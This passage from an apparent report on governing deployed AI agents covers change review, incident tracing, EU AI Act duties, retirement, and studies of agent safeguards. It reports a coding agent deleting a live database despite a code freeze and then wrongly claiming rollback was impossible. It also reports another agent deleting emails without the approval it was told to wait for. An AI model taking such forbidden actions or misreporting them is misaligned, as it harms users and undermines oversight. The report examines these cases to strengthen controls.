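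Companies can also graduate autonomy, which means loosening the approval rules as an agent proves reliable and tightening them again when it doesn't. Frequent approval of the agent's proposals may not show that it is reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. If employees have approved the agent's last 1,000 emails without changes, the shop should still have someone who hasn't seen those approvals check a random sample against the order records before it lets the agent send emails on its own. Giving the agent this permission should also go through change review, because it alters what the agent may do.

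## Changes, incidents and retirement: duties that continue after release

The release record that the head of payments signed and the test results attached to it cover only one combination of model, instructions, tools and refund policy. The results may not hold for another combination. Ge and colleagues note that changes to an agent's prompts, models or interfaces can affect behaviour that its developers had already accepted. The shop therefore needs a change review to decide whether a modified agent must be assessed or approved again.

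### What should trigger a review

IMDA suggests four kinds of trigger. Technical triggers include model updates and modified tools. Environmental triggers are changes in the agent's surroundings, such as when the shop starts selling phones, which cost more than kettles and attract more fraud. Performance triggers are unusual behaviour or worse results, such as a jump in refused claims. Regulatory triggers are changes in the law, such as a new consumer right to a refund.

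Somebody has to watch for new product lines, bad results and new laws, because these don't arrive as change requests from an engineer. Some technical changes are also easy to miss. A model developer may update a model without changing its name, so the shop should use a fixed version if the developer offers one. It can also run the same 50 old claims through a test copy of the agent every night and start a review if the decisions suddenly change. Developers eventually withdraw old models, so the shop should plan its next review well before the fixed version's withdrawal date.

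IMDA also grades changes by risk. Minor ones, such as refinements to a prompt, can have a lighter review. Material ones, such as a new model or more autonomy, may need a full governance review. Critical ones, which affect high-stakes decisions, may call for an immediate new risk assessment. Four changes to the refund agent might come out like this:

| Change | Likely grade | What could go wrong | What the shop does again |
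|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt now asks the agent to be "more understanding" | Minor | The agent gives in to customers who insist | All automatic tests |
| A new model version | Material | Any behaviour may change | All eight release tests and a short staged rollout |
| The refund limit rises from £200 to £500 | Material, perhaps critical | No employee checks claims between the two amounts | The risk score, tests on larger claims, and a decision on the daily cap |
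| A new tool sends replacement products | Material | A customer gets both a refund and a new kettle, or an attacker picks the delivery address | The threat model, the tool's permissions and all eight tests |

The grade for prompts is the least convincing. Adding two words to a prompt could make the agent more generous in thousands of conversations, and nobody can tell this from reading the change. The shop can use a lighter approval process for prompt changes, but it shouldn't test them any less, since the automatic tests are easy to repeat.

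Raising the refund limit, by contrast, changes one number and leaves the agent's reasoning the same, but a faulty agent could now reach the £25,000 daily cap after 50 refunds instead of 125. The agent will also pay larger genuine claims, so the normal daily total will rise and somebody will soon ask for a higher cap. The shop should decide on the limit and the cap in the same review.

Comparing two versions of an agent requires looking at their individual errors as well as their scores. Suppose the old model disagreed with employees on 24 of the 1,000 past claims and the new one disagrees on 30. The new model agrees on 97%, so it just passes. If the two models share 20 of these errors, the old one made 4 that the new one avoids, and the new one makes 10 that the old one didn't. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that unfavourable to the new one about 9% of the time, so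 the scores are weak evidence that it is worse. Reading the ten claims may give a clearer answer. If eight of them involve gift cards, the shop has found a fault that the average score didn't show, and employees can handle gift-card claims until the engineers fix it.

### New approval, new credentials

If the refund agent's credentials stay valid when its model changes, the new model can make payments under an approval given to the old one. Re-attestation prevents this by requiring the agent, after a material change, to prove again what it is and what it may do before other systems accept its requests. When the model developer announces such a change, for example a capability upgrade, the deployer withdraws the old credentials and issues new ones once the review is complete.

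The shop can automate most of this. When the head of payments approves a version, software computes a fingerprint of its model name, instructions, tools and policy. The program that issues a credential for each conversation checks the running agent against that fingerprint and issues nothing if they differ. If an engineer edits the prompt without a review, the agent can't make payments in new conversations. Conversations that began before the edit keep their credentials until they end.

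The fingerprint can include only what the shop can see. If the developer changes the model but keeps the version name, the fingerprint still matches, and the shop must rely on the developer's announcement or the shop's own nightly claims to detect the change.

### When a change counts as a substantial modification

The EU AI Act has a separate test for whether a high-risk system's old assessment still counts, which is whether the system has been substantially modified. This test therefore applies to the shop's hiring agent but not its refund agent. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

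A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. Under the original text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, this is so even if the same deployer simply goes on using it. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. For the hiring agent, the test might work like this:

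| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| A new layout for rejection emails | Probably not, because it hardly affects compliance |
| A new model that the first assessment did not mention | Probably, if accuracy, robustness or bias changes |
| A new model, under an update procedure that the first assessment described in detail | Arguably not |
| Ranking current employees for promotion as well | Yes, because the purpose changes |

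For a change to count as "foreseen", authorities will presumably expect the provider to have specified which parts may change, within what limits and after which tests. If writing "we may change the model" in the documentation were enough, a provider could claim to have foreseen every later model, and the rule would have little effect. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents whose behaviour changes while they run.

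If the shop substantially modifies a hiring agent it bought, it may become the new provider and have to do the assessment itself. CERRE points out that the original vendor may then have to help the shop comply, even if the vendor has never sold a high-risk system. In June 2026, CERRE called for clear limits on that duty. A month later, the EU's amendment specified what help vendors must give.

### Agents that learn from their own runs

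Some agents change without anyone editing them. Huo and colleagues want organisations to build lessons from past trajectories into the agent. They consider learning from failure necessary for automation to last, because the error rate should fall over time. In some of the research they survey, agents do part of this themselves. In one method, the agent writes a short reflection after each failed attempt and reads it before the next.

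They also warn that learned skills can be mistaken, contradict each other, or lead the agent away from what the organisation intended. These risks lead them to ask who audits a change that an agent makes to its own behaviour, a question they leave unanswered.

Customers complain when the refund agent wrongly refuses a claim, but almost nobody complains about receiving money they weren't entitled to. If the agent learns from complaints, it will therefore see many examples of being too strict and few of being too generous. It might conclude that customers who write three times are usually telling the truth. Huo and colleagues advise checking that the agent does better on similar tasks afterwards, but this lesson would appear to pass that check because complaints would fall. The shop would notice the problem only if its tests included claims it knows to be false.

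One workable approach is for whoever reviews an engineer's changes to review the agent's too. The agent can propose a lesson but can't add it to its own instructions. If it proposes one for every 200 claims, the shop gets about 50 a month. An employee reads them once a week, discards the bad ones, and runs the automatic tests on the rest as a batch. If the batch fails, the engineers test each half separately to find the lesson that caused the failure. The agent learns more slowly this way, and the review won't catch a harmful lesson that sounds sensible and passes the tests. But every change is recorded with a date and a name, and the shop can undo it.

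Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a change in a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A provider could specify, for example, that the hiring agent may learn new names for existing qualifications but may not change how it treats career gaps. This exception is hard to apply to free-text lessons because nobody can list them in advance. Article 15 also requires providers of learning systems to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later ones, as when a hiring agent learns from its own past shortlists.

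### From an alert to a new test

In January, five customers reply on the same day that their refunds were too large, which sets off one of the shop's alerts. The next morning an employee reads the conversations and finds that all five had bought two or more of the same product and returned one. The employee sets the payment tool to hold refunds on such orders, while other refunds continue. Before anyone attempts a repair, which could destroy the evidence, the engineers save copies of the logs, the agent's memory and its configuration.

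They then compare every recent refund with the original invoice and find 31 overpayments, averaging £38 and totalling £1,178. Only five of the 31 customers had complained, so the complaints alone would not have revealed most of the overpayments.

Finding the cause is harder. In one trajectory, a customer returns one of two kettles. The order tool reports a price of £76, the agent plans a refund of £76, the payment tool checks the amount against the order and accepts it, and an email confirms the refund. Each step is reasonable given the one before.

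Huo and colleagues describe this search for the faulty step as an open research problem. In a run of 50 to 200 steps, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, and even the best models are only modestly accurate at locating it. One benchmark compares three ways for a model to search: reading the whole run at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving it. A newer method, AgentRx, first has a model write rules that a correct run should satisfy, then checks each step against them and passes the results to a judge.

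Whether the check locates the error depends on the rule. "The refund must not exceed the price in the order" holds at every step of the kettle run, so it misses the error, while "The refund must equal the invoice price of the returned item" points to the order tool's reply, which came before the agent had decided anything. To test whether that reply caused the error, the engineers replay the run from that point with simulated tools, 20 times with £76 and 20 times with £38. If the agent refunds the right amount in all 20 runs with the corrected price and in none of the others, the reply caused the error.

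The company that supplies the order database had updated it the previous Thursday. The price field used to hold the price of one item and now holds the total for all the items. The shop hadn't changed its agent, and the payment tool's check had relied on the same field. The update was a technical trigger under IMDA's scheme, but another company made it, and nobody told the shop.

The engineers could have the payment tool take the price from the invoice. This is better than instructing the agent to divide the price by the quantity, which would work only until the supplier changed the field back. The shop also asks the supplier to announce such changes and adds a nightly check that prices and quantities in the database match what customers paid.

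Huo and colleagues suggest letting an agent try to recover before people roll back its work or escalate the case, for instance by reflecting on its error and trying again. That is reasonable for a failed search, but here the agent would have read the same wrong price again, and a second attempt can't recover money already paid.

Finally, the shop turns the incident into a test. IMDA recommends that organisations feed their monitoring findings back into their evaluations. A test with two kettles would catch an exact repeat, but Huo and colleagues warn that feedback which is too specific may not carry over to related failures. The shop therefore also adds tests for three-for-two offers, boxed sets and orders with discount codes, and every later version has to pass them all.

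### What the law requires after release

The AI Act leaves it to the shop to deal with the overpayments. If the agent had instead sent out strangers' addresses, the GDPR could have required the shop to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. More duties apply to the hiring agent, and most of them fall on its provider.

Under post-market monitoring, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to judge whether the system still complies. Where relevant, monitoring includes how the system interacts with other AI systems. Monitoring must be proportionate to the risks, and the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027.

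For the hiring agent, the provider might compare shortlisting rates for men and women every month. Much of the data will have to come from employers, because the provider can't see whom they hired. Providers should therefore specify in their contracts what data customers will send back.

Article 73 covers serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to one of the following:

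- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A hiring agent is most likely to cause the third of the four harms. If it systematically ranked women lower, it could breach the EU's rules against discrimination at work. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the Commission's draft guidance treats misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents or malfunctions. But under the Act's definition, a drop in accuracy is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four harms.

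The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives these deadlines:

| Incident | When the provider must report | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | Immediately after establishing a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident |
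| A death | As soon as it establishes or suspects a causal link | 10 days after becoming aware |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | Immediately | 2 days after becoming aware |

An infringement can count as widespread if it harms people's collective interests in at least two EU countries other than the one where it began or where the provider is based. An Irish vendor whose agent discriminates against applicants in France and Germany might therefore have two days to report the incident instead of fifteen.

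The reporting period can also start before the provider knows about the incident, because it runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. If an employer takes ten days to pass on a complaint, the provider may have only five days left to report. The provider can send an incomplete first report and fill in the rest later.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If engineers discover that a prompt makes the agent discriminate, it is safer to stop the rankings, save a copy of everything and inform the authority before rewriting the prompt.

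The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists deployers' own duties. A deployer must monitor the agent. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the reporting duties in Article 73.

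The employer must also keep any of the agent's automatic logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. As with the refund agent's trajectories, complaints can come late and the logs are full of personal details, so the employer should base the period on how long applicants have to bring a claim, and record the reason.

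These duties start on different dates. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 72 appears to have the same date. But for uses such as hiring, the amended *Article 113* postpones until 2 December 2027 the rules on which systems are high-risk and what those systems must do. The employer's duties start on that day too, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* confirms, so it is doubtful whether anyone must report an incident with a hiring agent before then. The European Commission published draft reporting guidance and a form in September 2025, and providers can already practise with both.

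### Retiring an agent

Suppose the shop replaces its refund agent with a vendor's product. Under AWS's scheme, the old agent first becomes "deprecated", meaning nobody may connect anything new to it, and then "decommissioned". The shop starts with its agent registry, which AWS says should list each agent's identifier, state, owner, capabilities and dependencies.

The dependencies come first, because people may have forgotten which other systems rely on the agent. If the shop's stock agent counts damage claims from the refund agent, it will receive none after the switch. It may treat the missing claims as a lack of defects and order 500 more of a badly made kettle. AWS recommends analysing dependencies before the shutdown, then automating the remaining steps: removing the agent's resources, revoking its permissions, updating the registry and notifying dependent systems.

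The old agent should stop taking new claims, and employees or the new agent should finish the open ones. The shop then cancels the old agent's access to the order database, the payment provider and the email system. An engineer can check this by trying each old credential and confirming that it fails. The shop must keep the trajectories available for as long as customers can dispute a refund, and put a named person in charge of them, since the agent's owner may move to another job. The shop no longer needs the agent's memory of customers, and should delete it unless a dispute or investigation requires it.

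The shop also needs people who can do the work if the replacement fails. IMDA warns that as agents take over routine tasks, staff can lose basic skills and forget how to carry out critical processes by hand. After the agent has handled most claims for two years, the four trained employees listed in the release record may have left or forgotten the procedure. Processing refunds by hand for a day every few months would show whether the fallback still works.

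Many agents never get a planned retirement. AWS describes agents that keep running with active permissions long after they have been replaced. Nobody reads their alerts or updates their defences, but anyone who can send one a message may still be able to use its access. AWS recommends reviewing all agents every quarter, including those that employees built with no-code tools.

A registry doesn't include agents that nobody registered, so an employee should also list the credentials that the shop's payment provider, database and email system still accept, and match them against the registry. If nobody claims a credential, the shop can suspend it and see who complains, but the employee should first look up what it has been used for in the past few months. Suspending it is fine if the agent writes weekly sales reports but risky if it pays suppliers.

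## Whether the checklists are followed and whether they prevent harm

Working through the shop's checklist, from the first risk score to the last cancelled credential, takes employees a good deal of time. There is no good count of how many organisations use such a checklist. Researchers have instead looked for evidence of individual checks in company publications, the code of open-source agents and accounts from engineers. Much of this evidence predates the official frameworks of 2026 and the rest comes from their first months, so it shows how common the checks were before the frameworks had time to have much effect.

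### What companies disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used general-purpose agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They filled in 45 fields about each agent using public information up to the end of 2025, and gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. They found no information for 17% of all fields and 56% of the safety fields (135 of 240). The developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and there was no information about testing by outsiders for 23 agents. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four had none, although they run on their own.

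A company may test thoroughly and publish nothing, so these figures don't measure how many safeguards are missing. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its agent platform but released neither the method nor the results. A shop choosing a vendor still can't rely on tests it knows nothing about. The index also leaves out agents that companies build for themselves and agents with a single job, so the refund agent would not have been included.

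Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, checked which controls a reader could reconstruct from 63 public documents about agents, of which 46 were research papers:

| Feature | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
| Records of what it did | 37 | 23 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| A checker that is independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
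| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way for affected people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

The coding rules were strict. Retrying a failed task did not count as repair, and a feedback form counted in full only if the document explained how someone would review the complaint. One main coder did the classification, and the sample favoured documents with plenty of technical detail, so the counts don't show how common the controls are. A research paper on how well an agent uses a browser, for example, need not discuss complaints. The right-hand column is more informative because it shows how often a document mentioned human review or rollback without making clear when it happens or which effects it covers.

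### What the code contains

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects on GitHub. It found that 87% had ordinary software tests and 61% had security or safety tests, but only eight projects (5%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks.

Controls were much more common than attacks on them. In 148 projects the agent could run commands on its host computer. Of these, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation and 103 had a sandbox or similar isolation. But Dai and colleagues recorded only whether a control existed, not whether it worked, and they often found that an agent could do the same thing in several ways that were not equally controlled. In the shop, an employee might have to approve a £300 refund that the agent proposes in a chat, while a nightly job that retries failed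 refunds calls the payment provider without approval.

The Tangent study counted tests instead of projects. It found that only about 7% to 8% of the tests in open-source agent projects target security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, according to Huo and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote Tangent. This is compatible with the 61% figure, because a project with one security test among 500 others counts as having security tests.

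Having tests is also weak evidence that they catch anything. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied ten popular agents, all with working automatic tests. They concentrated on the code that handles the model's output, because that code turns a model's mistake into an action. On average, the existing tests ran only 44% of the lines in that code. The researchers then used mutation testing, which means planting small faults in the code and checking whether any test fails. In the shop, a planted fault might change the payment tool's limit from £200 to £2,000, and if the only test were a £40 refund, it would still pass.

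All ten projects had automatic tests and could truthfully have ticked a checklist item requiring them. But those tests caught an average of 34% of the planted faults, from 4% to 71% depending on the agent. Xiong and colleagues also built a tool that writes better tests, and it found 122 real faults, 88 of them previously unknown.

### How teams run agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that build agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, both conducted between April and November 2025. It focuses on the 86 respondents whose agents were in live use or a pilot.

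Many of these teams limited their agents' autonomy. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% reported that their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had engineers set the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely. The most common form of evaluation was having people check the output, which 74% reported, although only 31 respondents answered that question.

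Testing and security were weaker. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test cases with expected answers, which makes it hard to write acceptance criteria like the shop's. The interviewed teams put correct output ahead of security and relied largely on restrictions such as read-only access, although 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data.

The teams limited their agents mainly because unrestricted ones were unreliable. It is encouraging for the checklists that engineers arrived at some of the same measures on their own, but this also means that a company may have adopted those measures without being influenced by a checklist. The sample came largely from professional networks and events about agents. It also contained few failures, because a team that had abandoned its agent would not appear among the 86. The survey therefore can't show that short runs and human checks made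 the surviving agents succeed.

### Three incidents and the missing items

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies. It then reported that the deletion could not be undone, but Lemkin tried a rollback and it worked.

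The missing checklist item was least privilege. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's access still allowed it to delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and live databases. The rollback item was in place, but it saved the data only because Lemkin didn't believe the agent's claim that rollback wouldn't work.

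It is less clear whether a checklist would have prevented an incident in February 2026, when the agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta. Yue had first tried OpenClaw on a small test inbox, where it waited for approval as instructed. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and the instruction to wait was lost. An approval gate enforced by the system would have prevented the deletions, and a test on an inbox of realistic size might have. But a person filling in a checklist the day before could have ticked both "approval required" and "tested before use".

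The third case is a data theft through Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft that many businesses had connected to their customer databases at Salesforce. In August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift credentials to copy data from those databases. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) dates the thefts to between 8 and 18 August. More than 700 organisations may have been affected. The agent had not malfunctioned, so testing its answers would not have helped. Short-lived credentials with a narrow scope would have limited the damage, but the stolen ones worked until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them on 20 August.

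Someone who already knows how an incident ended can nearly always find a matching item on a list of 50. Incident reports also omit the companies that skipped the same item and came to no harm. Suppose that 20 of 30 reported database deletions happened at companies without separate databases. If two-thirds of all companies lack separate databases, this is the share we would expect if the item made no difference. If only one-third lack them, those companies are four times as likely as the others to suffer a deletion. Nobody has the figures to tell which case is true.

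A fairer test would be to predict which item should stop which kind of incident, then check those predictions against the next 30 incidents. The shop can do this on a small scale by writing down the failure it expects each new item on its list to catch, then looking back after a year.

### An experiment on who is responsible

Controlled experiments avoid the problem of hindsight. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested several common safeguards on teams of agents. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

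The two goals were deliberately incompatible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Treatment cost $4,000, sending a patient home cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost $1,445 per patient, averaged across all 100, even if the program treated nobody else. To stay within $1,000 per patient, it could treat only 14 people, at best half the sepsis cases.

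A single agent usually made safer choices than a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of them, the teams' sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two other models the gap was about 35 points, and with the remaining two it was 5 points or less.

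The researchers then changed how the team worked. The table shows the average gain over the ordinary team across the models, and how much of it disappeared once they accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it:

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
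| One agent working alone | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both the lead and the specification | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, was responsible for the safety of the whole system, and could change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. Only the lead and the specification together closed the gap reliably. The lead alone had uneven results on two models, and the specification alone helped modestly and inconsistently. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either.

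Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often and were more likely to treat any harm they saw as outside their task. The specification seems to have worked instead by making each programmer more cautious.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour from the transcripts. It knew how each run had ended, which may have biased its classifications even though it was told to rely on quotations. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the combined measure again worked best, but diffusion of responsibility clearly explained the gap for only one model. The researchers also chose tasks where earlier work had found a gap,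 and they tested only Claude models. Higher safety scores came with worse results on cost, so the safeguards changed the team's priorities and did not make it better at both goals.

The most useful result for a checklist is that naming a lead with the power to change things worked better than giving everyone a general duty. This may not hold for the people who run agents, although the idea of diffused responsibility originally came from studies of people. If the shop's stock, refund and email agents ever work as a team, the experiment is a reason to make one of them, or one employee, responsible for what the customer finally receives.

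### What happened with checklists in surgery

The most thorough tests of safety checklists on people come from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied eight hospitals in eight countries that introduced a surgical checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients before the change to 0.8% among 3,955 patients after it, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

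*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined 101 hospitals in Ontario, which had made public reporting of checklist use compulsory. It compared over 100,000 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with a similar number in the three months after. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

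The Ontario study was not simply too small to find the effect. Its results are compatible with a drop of about 20% in the odds of death, but not with the near halving at the eight hospitals. There are several possible reasons for the difference:

- The eight hospitals had local teams to introduce the checklist, train staff and collect data. In Ontario the hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but Leape (2014), in an editorial called *The Checklist Conundrum*, argued that the staff had probably not really used the list.
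- Ontario had less room to improve. Four of the eight hospitals were in poorer countries, and deaths there fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. At the four in rich countries they fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.
- The first study may have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and staff who know that researchers are watching may take more care with everything.

A Norwegian trial helps to separate these explanations. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) describes how two hospitals introduced the checklist one surgical specialty at a time, in random order, so that the specialties still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. A checklist can therefore reduce harm in a rich country when staff are trained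 to use it, though two hospitals provide only limited evidence of how much.

Checklists are easier to follow and evaluate in surgery than for AI agents. A surgical team is in one room, its checklist takes a few minutes, and hospitals already count deaths. An agent's checklist is longer, people in several companies work through it over months, and many of the harms go unnoticed, as when 26 overpaid customers never complained to the shop. Since Ontario's hospitals reported nearly full compliance without a clear benefit, a company's completed agent checklist is weak evidence that its agent is safe.

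### Are the lists just box-ticking?

Critics of checklists would take Ontario as typical, because once a manager, a customer or a regulator wants to see a completed list, completing it becomes the goal. The list may even do harm if a manager sees 50 ticks and stops asking questions. Staufer and colleagues see a weaker form of "safety-washing" in the agent industry, where companies publish high-level safety frameworks but selectively disclose the evidence needed to judge the risk.

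People usually reply that each item should require evidence instead of a tick. The shop's logging item already does, with its monthly sample of 20 refunds.

But people can also prepare evidence for show. A team that knows which tests an auditor will look at can make sure those tests pass, and a thick folder of screenshots may prove no more than a tick. A tougher standard, based on mutation testing, is to break a control on purpose and see whether the checklist reveals it. The shop could remove the daily cap from a test copy of the payment tool and give the copy to the employee who runs the release tests. If every test passes, the item "Daily cap tested" was worthless, even if the person who ticked it was sincere. The false refund requests that the shop slips into its approval queue work the same way.

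If good evidence for one item takes an hour a month, a list of 50 items takes more than a week of work every month, and people who have to prove too much will start cutting corners again. The shop would do better to demand strong evidence for perhaps ten items, those that guard against large or irreversible harm, and accept a tick for the others. It should also drop items that have never caught anything, unless they guard against serious harm. An item like the daily cap, which exists for a rare disaster, may be essential even if it has never caught anything.

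### What nobody has measured

Agent checklists still have no equivalent of the surgical studies. No published study compares harm at organisations that follow an agent checklist with harm at similar organisations that don't. No one has measured which items prevent the most harm, or whether employees would prevent more harm by spending the checklist time on something else.

It is hard to measure whether checklists prevent harm, partly because there is no common count of incidents. Companies rarely publish their agents' mistakes, and those that monitor carefully will find more of them, so a good checklist could make a company look worse. A trial would also have to be large. If 10% of organisations have a serious agent incident each year and a checklist halves this, a trial would need about 430 organisations with the checklist and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.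 If only 1% have an incident each year, it would need about 4,700 in each group.

Trials of single items are more practical. A large company could copy the Norwegian design and introduce a new control to its agents in random order. Even the shop could run a trial by randomly assigning the false requests in its approval queue to two versions of the approval screen. If employees catch 60% of them with the old screen and 80% with the new one, about 80 requests per screen would probably be enough to show the difference. At five requests a week in total, collecting all 160 would take around seven months.
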